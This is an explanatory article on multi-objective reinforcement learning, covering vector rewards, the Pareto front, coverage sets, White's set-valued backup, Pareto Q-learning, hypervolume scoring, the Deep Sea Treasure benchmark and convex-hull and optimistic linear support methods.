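# Multi-objective reinforcement learning with vector rewards and the Pareto front

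## Vector rewards, Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once, and receives a separate reward for each. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single reward number, so the task is to find the behaviour that scores highest. When there are several rewards, the behaviour that does best on one goal often does worse on another, so a person or a rule has to choose among a range of compromises. The compromises that no other behaviour beats on every goal make up the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

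In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, an introduction to the field, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue that most real decisions involve several objectives. They give the examples of a dam, whose operators want electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding, and a doctor, who wants a treatment that works and has few side effects.

### Learning from a single reward

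The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent takes an *action* in the environment's current *state*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. For software that runs a city's buses, the state might be the position of every bus and the length of every queue. An action might send one bus down one street, and the reward might be minus the number of minutes passengers waited. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation.

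A good step now can lead to bad ones later, so the agent aims at the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Chance events, such as rain or a bus breakdown, also affect the return, so researchers compare policies by their *expected* return, the average over many runs, and call this the policy's value.

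The usual formal model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, a discount factor γ, and a distribution μ over starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

### A reward for every objective

A *multi-objective Markov decision process*, or MOMDP, changes one of the six parts. Its reward function returns a vector, which is a list of d numbers with d at least 2, one for each objective. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), for instance, trades off three objectives for a lorry: safety, time and energy. The agent's discounted reward vectors, added up entry by entry and averaged over runs, give the policy's *value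 vector*:

**V**(π) = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …]

Here E is the average over runs, and Vᵢ(π) is the entry for objective i. Two vectors may have no order, unlike two single numbers, where either one is larger or they are equal.

Suppose a transport authority serves two districts and can adopt one of four plans. Each plan is a policy, each district's benefit is an objective, and the pair of benefits is the plan's value vector.

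| Plan | District 1 | District 2 | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| R | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| S | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols, π dominates π′ when Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every i, and Vⱼ(π) > Vⱼ(π′) for some j. Q dominates S because each district gets 4 under Q and 3 under S. P has a much higher total than S but does not dominate it, because District 2 gets 1 under P and 3 under S.

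The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no available policy dominates. If Π is the set of all available policies,

PF(Π) = {π in Π : no π′ in Π dominates π}.

P, Q and R are all on the front. Moving from P to Q takes 5 from District 1 and gives 3 to District 2. Moving from Q to R takes 3 from District 1 and gives 5 to District 2, and moving from P to R takes 8 from District 1 and gives 8 to District 2. Any move between these points leaves one district worse off, so none of the three dominates another. P and R share the highest total, 10, while Q has the highest minimum, 4.

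Whether an option is on the Pareto front depends on what else is available, so an option on the front isn't necessarily preferable to one off it. S is off the front because Q dominates it, yet S leaves its worse-off district with three times as much as P or R does. Someone who cares mainly about the worse-off district would choose S over P, and rejects S only because Q is available. If Q needed a bridge that the city cannot build, S would join the front.

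### Utility functions and coverage sets

Choosing a single plan from the front requires a preference. A *utility function* u, which many papers call a scalarisation function, expresses this preference by turning a value vector into a single number. If u adds the two benefits, P and R tie for first place, but if u takes the lower of the two benefits, Q ranks first. The most common choice of u is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective's value by a fixed weight and adds the results.

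Researchers usually assume that utility functions are *monotonically increasing*, meaning that getting more of one objective without getting less of any other never lowers utility. If the authority's preferences satisfy this weak assumption, Q is at least as good as S, so the authority can drop S before anyone decides how much each district matters.

The remaining policies may still include duplicates. If two timetables both yield (4, 4), the authority needs only one of them. A *coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every utility function in some family and excludes policies that are best for none. In symbols, the first condition is that for every u in the family there is a π in C, the coverage set, with u(**V**(π)) ≥ u(**V**(π′)) for all π′ in Π. For the family of all monotonically increasing functions, one policy for each value vector on the front is enough,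 which here means P, Q and R. A narrower family allows a smaller set. For example, an authority that is certain it wants the highest total needs only one policy, either P or R.

Hayes and colleagues advise against assuming at the outset that the solution is the whole Pareto front, because the front can be very large and take a lot of computation to find, and much of it may be worthless to the user. They recommend that the designer start from what the user already knows about their preferences, decide which kinds of policy are acceptable, and only then work out which set of policies to look for.

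### Seeing the trade-off before choosing

Advocates often say that vector rewards make trade-offs explicit. In the transport example, the authority can see from the table that if it chooses Q over P, District 1 loses five units and District 2 gains three, and it can debate whether that is fair. If the authority had instead told the agent to maximise total benefit, the agent would have returned P or R, with the software breaking the tie arbitrarily, and everyone might never have learned that Q was possible. The decision to rank plans by their total would have ruled out Q before anyone knew what the plans were.

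Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that, for ethical objectives, separate rewards for safety, fairness and efficiency reveal trade-offs that a single number would hide. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) give a more practical reason for separate rewards in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. Setting weights in advance requires people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which is much harder than choosing among real alternatives. Their example is a railway line that would speed up commuting but spoil a beautiful view. A planner could put a price on the view, perhaps from the fall in nearby house prices, but may find it more natural to compare the possible networks and choose one. The argument is stronger when the planner is a committee whose members disagree.

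People still have to choose a policy from the Pareto set. Ghasemi and Crowley concede that this choice remains underdetermined, since moral objectives usually lack a common scale. A vector reward lets people make the value judgement when they can see how much of one objective they would give up for another.

### The case against tuning one reward by hand

The usual alternative is to combine every goal into one reward and adjust it until the behaviour looks right. For the dam, an engineer might set a large penalty for a flood, a reward for each unit of power and a smaller penalty whenever the fields go short of water. The engineer then trains the agent, watches what it does, changes the numbers and retrains it. Hayes and colleagues raise five objections to this process.

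The engineer stops at the first acceptable policy and never sees what other weights would have produced, so the result may be far from the best available. There is good evidence that people work this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of all eight publications that described their design process. There is also evidence that the results are poor. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a small grid problem in which an agent should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy departed significantly from what they intended. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) notes that this kind of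 tuning is surprisingly hard even with as few as four weights.

Language models have since taken over much of the work of designing rewards. They write a reward as code, read the training results and revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compared six such systems and found that extra rounds brought diminishing returns. This is probably because most of the rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. High scores also did not reliably indicate good behaviour. Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe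 pain. Automation has made the search for rewards faster but not much better informed. A vector reward would not have prevented the robot's excessive force either, unless someone had included contact force as one of its entries.

The second complaint is that an engineer who sets the numbers is deciding for the people responsible, such as the government that owns the dam, and has to guess their preferences. The engineer also has to guess how the numbers will affect behaviour, because doubling the reward for power doesn't necessarily double the power produced.

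Separate objectives also help an agent explain its decisions. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has run into a vase and destroyed it, and whose owner asks why it did not swerve. An agent trained on a single reward could report only that swerving would have lowered its expected value by, say, 3.451. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the risk of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then consider whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, which is a prediction error, or whether the estimate was right but the extra risk was worth taking, which means the utility function is wrong. These faults need different repairs, and the owner could not tell them apart from the single number.

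The fourth complaint is that some preferences cannot be written as a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose a bus gives the districts (3, 0) on Monday and (0, 3) on Tuesday, and the authority cares about whichever district gets less overall. Each district receives 3 over the two days, so the utility is 3. A reward equal to each day's minimum would be 0 on both days, for a total of 0. Preferences for fairness often depend on overall totals in this way.

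Finally, people's preferences change. An agent trained on one reward then needs retraining and may behave badly while it adapts, whereas an agent that already has a set of policies can switch to a different one.

For a direct comparison, Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, where a controller must move a piston so that the clutch engages both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one reward that covered both aims implicitly, and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original. This gives the complaint about blind search only limited support, because a patient engineer could have found the same policies by trying more single rewards. The complaint about explanation can also be partly answered, because a designer can record each component separately while training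 on their sum, as some of the language-model systems already do to guide their revisions. More care and better records cannot resolve the mathematical complaint, which defenders of the single reward have also contested most.

### One policy or a set of policies

If the user's utility function is known and fixed at training time, a *single-policy* method returns the best policy for it. Otherwise, a *multi-policy* method returns a coverage set, from which the user can choose a policy later.

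Roijers and colleagues illustrate the need for a set of plans with the example of a transport system that must balance commuting time against pollution. Both have a monetary price, but the price of pollution credits changes daily on an open market, and computing a new plan every morning may be infeasible. It makes more sense to compute in advance a set that contains a best plan for every possible price, then look up the right one each day. Where there is no price to look up, as with the spoiled view, the planners choose from the same set by inspection. Hayes and colleagues add cases in which the user's preferences change over time, or in which the user reviews a choice before acting on it and reconsiders. They also describe an interactive approach, in which the agent questions the user during training and uses the answers to narrow its search to one policy.

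Finding a set of solutions takes more computation than finding one, so it needs a justification. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) gives two reasons that still motivate the work: preferences often become known only after the data are collected, and different users weigh the same objectives differently.

### Kinds of policy

A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state. A *non-stationary* policy may also depend on the time or on what has happened so far, including the *accrued reward*, the reward vector collected to date. Either kind can be *deterministic*, always taking the same action in the same circumstances, or *stochastic*, choosing actions at random with set probabilities.

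These distinctions hardly matter with one reward. By a classic theorem, which Roijers and colleagues restate, every infinite-horizon MDP with a discounted sum of rewards has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic, so a learner can ignore all other policies. The theorem fails with several objectives, and they adapt a counterexample that D. J. White published in 1982. It has one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). A deterministic stationary policy must repeat one action forever. With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action has value (10, 10), and no other fixed choice dominates it. Alternating between the first two actions, starting with the first, has value of about (15.8, 14.2), and it is better on both objectives whenever γ is above 0.5.

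Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the more familiar example of a delivery firm that must not neglect either of two large clients. The firm would neglect one of them if it always sent its truck to the other, but by keeping count of past deliveries it can send the truck to whichever client is behind.

Choosing between plans at random can have a similar effect. If the transport authority may toss a fair coin between P and R, each district's expected benefit is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and (5, 5) dominates Q. Q therefore belongs on the front if the choice is limited to the four fixed plans, but not if the authority would accept a coin toss. In many settings people would not accept one. Patients would probably object to a medicine picked at random, and Hayes and colleagues rule out any dam policy with some chance of opening the gates and emptying the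 reservoir onto the town below, however good its other outcomes.

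## Computing and learning the whole front in small problems, 1982 to 2014

The first methods for finding a whole Pareto front were planning methods, which assume that the planner already has the problem's transition probabilities and rewards. They extend *dynamic programming*, the standard way of solving an ordinary MDP, which works backwards. Once the planner has the best value obtainable from every state that could come next, the best value of the present state follows from the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

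V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

T is the transition function, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. A *backup* computes the right-hand side for a state and stores the result. Repeated backups of every state lead to the optimal values.

### Backing up a set of vectors

With vector rewards, a state usually has no single best value to store. D. J. White's answer, in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), was to store a set of vectors for each state and back up the whole set:

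Q(s, a) = R(s, a) ⊕ γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ND(Q(s, a₁) ∪ Q(s, a₂) ∪ …)

The symbol ⊕ means that the planner adds the reward vector to every vector in the set. ND means that it pools the results for all actions and deletes each vector that another one dominates. If an action can lead to several next states, the planner picks one stored vector from each, averages them weighted by the probability of each state, and repeats this for every possible combination.

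Suppose a dispatcher can send a bus by two routes, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The first route gives the two districts an immediate reward of (1, 0), and the bus ends the hour at depot X or depot Y with equal probability, depending on traffic. Earlier backups stored (8, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 8) for X, and (10, 0), (4, 6) and (2, 8) for Y. Three vectors at each depot give nine combinations. Each entry below is half the X vector, plus half the Y vector, plus (1, 0).

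| | Y: (10, 0) | Y: (4, 6) | Y: (2, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: (8, 0) | (10, 0) | (7, 3) | (6, 4) |
| X: (6, 4) | (9, 2) | (6, 5) | (5, 6) |
| X: (0, 8) | (6, 4) | (3, 7) | (2, 8) |

The second route gives (0, 1) now and always ends at Y, so it adds (10, 1), (4, 7) and (2, 9) to the pool. The planner discards five of the twelve vectors, because (6, 5) dominates both copies of (6, 4) and the second route's three vectors dominate (10, 0), (3, 7) and (2, 8). It stores the other seven.

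So two sets of three vectors have become a set of seven, and if the next backup combines two sets of seven, it will have 49 combinations to check. In general, an action with k possible next states and n vectors for each has nᵏ combinations. With ten next states and three vectors for each, that is 59,049.

### Policies that depend on the past

The backup also shows how non-stationary policies dominate stationary ones in White's one-state problem from the previous section, where the three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) and γ = 0.9. The first backup stores all three vectors. The second produces nine two-step plans. Taking the third action twice is worth (1.9, 1.9), which is lower on both objectives than the (3, 2.7) from taking the first action and then the second, so the backup deletes that plan and keeps the other eight. A third backup leaves 18. The set keeps growing even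 though the problem has one state and no chance events, because every useful way of alternating between the actions has its own value.

Other researchers, including K. Wakuta in *Optimal stationary policies in the vector-valued Markov decision process* (1992), kept to stationary policies, which are easier to run. *Solution Methods for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an R package on CRAN that collects the main exact methods, still cites a paper Wakuta published in 1995.

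Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, disproved White's theorem that his equations give exactly the front of the policies that depend only on the current state and the time. The counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions, which allows only 64 such policies. White's equations produce 13 vectors, including (30.0, −7.8), which none of the 64 policies achieves. A search through all 64 finds a front of six vectors.

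In the bus example, the entry (7, 3) requires the dispatcher to follow the plan worth (8, 0) from depot X and the plan worth (4, 6) from depot Y. If the bus can reach a third depot from either of them an hour later, and the two plans call for different actions there, a policy that depends only on the current depot and the time cannot follow both. Mifrani therefore let policies depend on past states as well. This raises the number of policies to 16,384, and their front consists of exactly the 13 vectors. White's equations are correct for this larger class. They also hold for White's original class if the transitions are deterministic or the problem has at most three time steps, the last of which involves no decision. In other problems, achieving a vector from the computed front may require a controller that records past states.

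A policy can make random choices instead of keeping that record. In *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) prove a set-valued Bellman equation for policies that may randomise but depend only on the current state and the time. They also warn that if a planner picks an attainable vector separately for each starting state, there may be no single policy that achieves all of the chosen vectors.

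Randomising also gives the front a simple shape. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows that when the agent minimises long-run average costs, the front is a surface made of flat pieces. Each corner is a deterministic policy, neighbouring corners differ in the action for just one state, and the points along an edge are mixtures of the policies at its two ends. *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2025) uses the same idea to construct the exact front for two objectives from its corner policies. Someone who cannot accept a random choice, like the patients in the previous section, still has to deal with White's growing sets.

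### Learning with a fixed order of priorities

Reinforcement learning, unlike dynamic programming, can work without a model of the environment. In 1998, Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari extended it to several criteria in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*. They ranked the criteria in advance, which removes the need for a front.

Their running example is a hungry ass standing midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other. If it tries to prevent every theft, it never moves and starves. A sensible compromise is to eat enough to survive while keeping thefts as low as possible. Gabor and his co-authors express this by capping the reward for food at the survival level, comparing policies on food first, and using thefts only to break ties. Without the cap, two policies would rarely tie on food, so thefts would hardly ever count.

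An order of this kind is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. It makes any two value vectors comparable, so there is a single best value again. Gabor and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a Bellman equation holds for such an order and some stationary policy is optimal. They also point out that a learner adapted from a single-reward algorithm must consider only the actions that tie for best on the first objective when it updates its estimate for the second. Otherwise the estimate is based on actions that the final policy will never take.

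They tested the idea on noughts and crosses, with winning or drawing as the first objective and a short game as the second. Their five opponents ranged from perfect to random. The learner with two objectives avoided defeat in 85% to 100% of the endings that its opponents could reach, compared with 73% to 76% for a learner that only tried not to lose. The advantage probably came from extra exploration rather than from vector rewards as such, because the second objective made untried moves look attractive. When the researchers gave the single-objective learner a standard exploration rule, it did about as well.

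### Pareto Q-learning

Most of this work builds on *Q-learning*, a single-reward method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It doesn't require the transition probabilities. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it has just received and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state s′.

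*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) combined Q-learning with White's sets. The resulting algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, searches for the whole front of deterministic non-stationary policies in a single run.

The main difficulty is updating the sets of vectors. Suppose the table holds three vectors for an action, and the next state's set now contains four. The agent can't tell which old vector should move towards which new one. Labelling the vectors works only while the sets stay the same. As the estimates shift during learning, new vectors appear and old ones become dominated, so the labels stop matching and the agent has to relearn the mismatched vectors from scratch.

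Van Moffaert and Nowé avoid the matching problem by storing two things for each state and action: the average immediate reward R̄(s, a), and the set ND(s, a) of non-dominated vectors obtainable afterwards. With deterministic transitions, a step of learning goes like this:

1. The agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward vector **r** and arrives in s′.
2. It pools the sets of all actions in s′, deletes the dominated vectors, and stores the result as ND(s, a) in place of the old set.
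3. It updates the average reward, R̄(s, a) ← R̄(s, a) + (**r** − R̄(s, a))/n, where n is the number of times it has taken a in s.
4. Whenever it needs the action's full set of values, it computes R̄(s, a) ⊕ γ ND(s, a).

The average needs many samples to settle, but it is a single vector, so the agent does not have to match it with others. The set of future vectors needs no matching either, because the agent replaces the whole set. If an action can lead to several states, the agent keeps a separate average and set for each, counts how often each state follows, and combines the sets using those frequencies. The number of combinations then multiplies, as in White's backup. Van Moffaert and Nowé do not formally prove that the algorithm converges, but they argue that it should because White's procedure and the average both converge.

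The agent also has to choose which action to try next when each action has a set of vectors instead of a number. Van Moffaert and Nowé propose three ways to rank the sets. Suppose one action offers (9, 1) and (4, 4), and another offers only (1, 9). Ranking by *hypervolume* compares the areas that the two sets dominate, measured from the origin, and favours the first action by 21 to 9. Ranking by *cardinality* pools all the sets, counts how many of each action's vectors no other vector dominates, and favours the first action by two to one. The *Pareto* ranking checks only whether an action has at least one such vector. Both do, so the agent picks between them at random.

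After training, a user chooses a vector from the starting state's set, and the agent must follow that vector from beginning to end to obtain it. If the agent only chose a non-dominated action at each state, it could end up with a dominated result. Suppose one road leads to a junction that offers (10, 0) or (1, 1), and another leads straight to (5, 5). At the junction neither option dominates the other, but a driver who takes the first road and then (1, 1) would have done better on both objectives by taking the second road.

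The stored averages make this possible. In an example from the paper, the user wants (2.2, 0.4), and the first action has an average immediate reward of (0.2, 0). The agent subtracts this reward from the target and, in the next state, takes an action worth the remaining (2.0, 0.4). With discounting, the agent looks for a future vector that equals the target when multiplied by γ and added to the immediate reward. This future vector becomes the new target. If chance events or unfinished learning prevent an exact match, the agent takes the action with the smallest total difference from the target across the objectives. That choice depends on the units, because an objective measured in large numbers contributes most of the difference.

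The method suits small problems because its table needs an entry for every state and action, and each entry holds a set that grows with the front. It was designed mainly for tasks that end and have a finite number of Pareto-optimal policies. In a task that never ends, the agent can return to a state repeatedly and act differently each time, so the sets can grow without limit. Van Moffaert and Nowé suggest two remedies. One is a rule from Wiering and de Jong (2007) that makes a policy take the same action whenever it returns to a state. This limits the number of policies, but by White's argument it can also rule out better ones. The other is to replace the table with a fitted curve or surface that represents the front, an idea close to later neural methods.

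In the same year, Wiering, Withagen and Drugan's *Model-based multi-objective reinforcement learning* described an agent that first explores to learn a model of the environment and then computes the Pareto-optimal policies by dynamic programming. The agent does not have to update sets during learning, but the planner still has to store and combine them.

Stochastic environments stayed difficult for much longer. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) write that successful methods for finding the front of deterministic policies had worked only in purely deterministic environments. They knew of no general algorithm that produced the front for deterministic policies with memory. Their own method solves a sequence of single-objective problems instead of backing up sets.

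### Scoring a set of policies

Researchers can plot a single-objective learner's progress as average reward over time. A multi-policy learner returns a set of policies, so they need a way to compare sets. They usually use hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point.

With the origin as the reference point, each of the transport plans P (9, 1), Q (4, 4) and R (1, 9) dominates a rectangle with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at the plan. The hypervolume is the area the three rectangles cover together. Along District 1's axis, the height of this area is 9 from 0 to 1, 4 from 1 to 4, and 1 from 4 to 9, so the hypervolume is 9 + 12 + 5 = 26. Without Q, the height from 1 to 4 falls to 1 and the hypervolume drops to 17. Adding the dominated plan S (3, 3) to the original three leaves the hypervolume at 26, because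 S's rectangle lies inside Q's. Van Moffaert and Nowé favour hypervolume because it is the only quality measure known to increase strictly with Pareto dominance.

The score depends heavily on the reference point. With the origin as reference, adding Q to the other two plans raises the score by 9, while adding P or R raises it by 5. With the reference at (−10, −10), Q still adds 9, but P and R each add 55. The total is then 306, and removing Q lowers it by only 3%, compared with 35% when the reference is the origin. With the reference at (1, 1), only Q contributes to the score. Moving the reference point closer therefore shifts the weight from extreme policies to compromises. Van Moffaert and Nowé advise choosing a pessimistic point, based on the worst value that any policy could produce on each objective. This keeps every policy in the score but tends to favour the extremes.

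Hypervolume also depends on the units of each objective. If the authority counts District 1's benefit in units a tenth the size, every hypervolume measured from the origin becomes ten times larger. The ranking of two sets stays the same, but the raw scores mean little outside a single problem. The ranking can change if the new scale has a different zero, as Fahrenheit does from Celsius, and the reference point does not move with it. It can also change if the new scale is logarithmic.

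Another score, *cardinality*, is the number of non-dominated vectors in the set. *Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbours, and lower is better. It is the sum, over all objectives, of the squared differences between adjacent sorted values, divided by one less than the number of vectors. *Expected utility* is the average utility users get when each picks their favourite policy from the set, given an assumed probability distribution over utility functions. In the last row below, the utility functions are weighted sums, with District 1's weight equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and District 2 getting the remainder.

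| Score | P, Q and R | P and R only |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from the origin | 26 | 17 |
| Cardinality | 3 | 2 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 34 | 128 |
| Expected utility, weighted sums | 7 | 7 |

All of these measures can mislead. A learner can raise its cardinality by adding (4.01, 3.99), which nobody needs once they have Q. It can get a very good sparsity score by returning a few nearly identical policies and missing the rest of the front. Expected utility best reflects the set's purpose, but it depends on the assumed users. Here Q does not increase it, because no user with a weighted sum would pick Q. But a user who cares about the worse-off district gets 4 with Q and 1 without it.

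### Deep Sea Treasure

The standard test problem of this period is Deep Sea Treasure, which Peter Vamplew and colleagues published in 2011. A submarine starts at the top left of a 10-by-11 grid and moves one square at a time. Each step subtracts 1 from the time objective, and reaching a treasure ends the run and adds its value to the treasure objective. The ten treasures are worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124, and the shortest routes to them take 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 13, 14, 17 and 19 steps. The front therefore has ten value vectors, and researchers can count how many an algorithm has found.

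Deep Sea Treasure is an easy test. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues point out in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (2021) that the submarine can reach only 60 squares and has four moves, so a table of every state and action needs only 240 entries. Nothing happens by chance, and the treasures never move, so an agent can memorise the routes. Cassimon and colleagues proposed a harder version, with up to 355,740 combinations of state and action, in which the submarine accelerates and has to save fuel as a third objective.

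Van Moffaert and Nowé ran Pareto Q-learning on the original version and measured hypervolume from a reference point of −25 for time and 0 for treasure. The full front scores 1,155. Pareto Q-learning was slower at first than the methods that search for one policy at a time, but it overtook them all with every ranking. With the Pareto ranking, it recovered all ten policies. That ranking also did best in a second test, a grid in which 5% of moves don't go as intended. The hypervolume and cardinality rankings kept sending the agent back to favoured regions, so it stopped updating some estimates elsewhere.

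They compared it with two learners that each ran ten times with evenly spaced weights. One judged an action by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and reached 957, although this method isn't guaranteed to find an optimal policy. The other used ordinary weighted sums and reached a reported 768. From about the 200th iteration it returned only two policies, the one-step trip to the treasure worth 1 and the 19-step trip to the treasure worth 124. Those two alone account for 762, about two thirds of the full score, so a learner can miss eight of the ten policies and still have a respectable hypervolume.

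## Weighted sums of objectives and the policies they miss, from 2005

In the Deep Sea Treasure test, the learner that used weighted sums found only two of the ten policies on the Pareto front. Longer training would not have produced the other eight, because none of them is the best under any choice of weights. Researchers still had good reasons to use weighted sums. How much the missing policies matter depends largely on whether the agent may act at random.

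### From many rewards back to one

A weighted sum gives each objective i a weight wᵢ and ranks policies by **w**·**V**(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + … Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the ranking, so researchers usually take weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Weighting the rewards before or after adding and averaging them gives the same result:

**w**·E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …] = E[**w**·**r**₁ + γ(**w**·**r**₂) + γ²(**w**·**r**₃) + …]

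The right-hand side is the expected return of an agent that receives the single number **w**·**r** at each step. Once the weights are fixed, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the problem, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a car passenger with a bad back who weights speed at 0.1, saving money at 0.5 and comfort at 0.4. At a speed bump, braking earns (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1), a weighted sum of 1, and accelerating earns (5, −0.2, −1), a weighted sum of 0, so the car should brake.

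Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues (2014), in *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty*, point out that this conversion works only for linear utility functions. It fails when utility is the lower of two districts' benefits, as in the example of the bus that served one district on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

Changing the weights gives the agent a new problem to solve. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) describes an early remedy that Natarajan and Tadepalli published in 2005. Their agent stores each policy it learns with its value vector. When the weights change, it rescores the stored vectors and resumes learning from the policy with the best score instead of starting again.

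An agent that already had a best policy for every possible weighting would not need to resume learning at all. A set of policies with this property is a *convex coverage set*, or CCS. In symbols, C is a convex coverage set if, for every **w** with no negative entries, some π in C satisfies

**w**·**V**(π) ≥ **w**·**V**(π′) for all π′ in Π.

### Convex hull value iteration

Barrett and Narayanan compute such a set by changing one step of White's backup. White's planner deletes a vector only if another vector dominates it. Theirs, *convex hull value iteration*, deletes every vector that is not needed for any weighting:

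Q(s, a) = E[**r**(s, a) + γ hull(Q(s′, a₁) ∪ Q(s′, a₂) ∪ …)]

Here "hull" keeps only the corners of the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the vectors. For any fixed **w**, the highest-scoring vector in each set satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation. Barrett and Narayanan use this fact to prove that the method finds an optimal policy for every weighting.

For the bus dispatcher in the previous section, White's backup left seven vectors: (10, 1), (9, 2), (7, 3), (6, 5), (5, 6), (4, 7) and (2, 9). If the authority will only ever use weighted sums, the dispatcher needs just (10, 1) and (2, 9). Four of the others lie on the straight line between these two, so their scores are always between the two end scores, and (7, 3) lies below the line. Both remaining vectors come from the second route, so the dispatcher can ignore the first.

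The worst case still takes a lot of computation, because every deterministic policy might be optimal for some weighting. Even in milder cases, with four or five objectives, combining sets of n vectors can multiply the work of an ordinary backup by n⁴. Barrett and Narayanan thought this tolerable for up to about five objectives, which covered nearly all the problems people were studying. In their test, an agent gathers two resources on a grid and loses whatever it is carrying if one of two enemies attacks. Six policies covered all the sensible weightings, ranging from fetching one resource while dodging both enemies to fetching both resources by walking straight through.

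They also suggest using the sets in reverse to infer an agent's preferences. An observer who sees the agent choose an action can rule out all the weights under which another action would have been better.

### Optimistic linear support

*Optimistic linear support* treats an ordinary single-reward solver as a black box and calls it repeatedly with different weights. Choosing the weights is difficult because there are infinitely many. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek developed the method for problems in which several agents coordinate a single decision, and Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues applied it to MOMDPs.

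For the transport authority, let w be District 1's weight and 1 − w District 2's. The planner first solves the problem for w = 1, which gives P (9, 1), and for w = 0, which gives R (1, 9). P and R score the same at w = 0.5, a *corner weight*, where the best known policy changes from one to the other. When the planner solves the problem again at this weight, P and R each score 5, Q (4, 4) scores 4 and S (3, 3) scores 3, so no policy scores higher than 5. No corner weights remain to be checked, and the planner stops after three solves with P and R as its convex coverage set.

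Suppose instead that a new bus lane raised Q to (6, 6). At equal weights the solver would return Q with a score of 6. This creates new corner weights at 0.375, where Q ties with R, and at 0.625, where Q ties with P. The solver finds no improvement at either, so the planner stops after five calls with all three plans.

Checking the corners is enough because the best available score forms a curve that only bends upwards as w varies. Each policy's score follows a straight line, and the best available score is the highest of these lines at each w. Between two neighbouring corner weights, one policy scores highest among those known, so the best known score is a straight line. The gap between an upward-bending curve and a straight line is largest at one end of the interval, so if there is no gap at either corner, there is none between them. Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues credit this theorem to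 H.-T. Cheng's 1988 thesis on planning with incomplete information.

The method is "optimistic" because the planner always tries the corner with the largest possible improvement next. The first two calls establish that no plan gives either district more than 9, so a plan worth (9, 9) could still exist. It would score 9 at equal weights, 4 more than P or R. If the planner runs out of time, the largest remaining possible improvement is also the most the authority could be missing.

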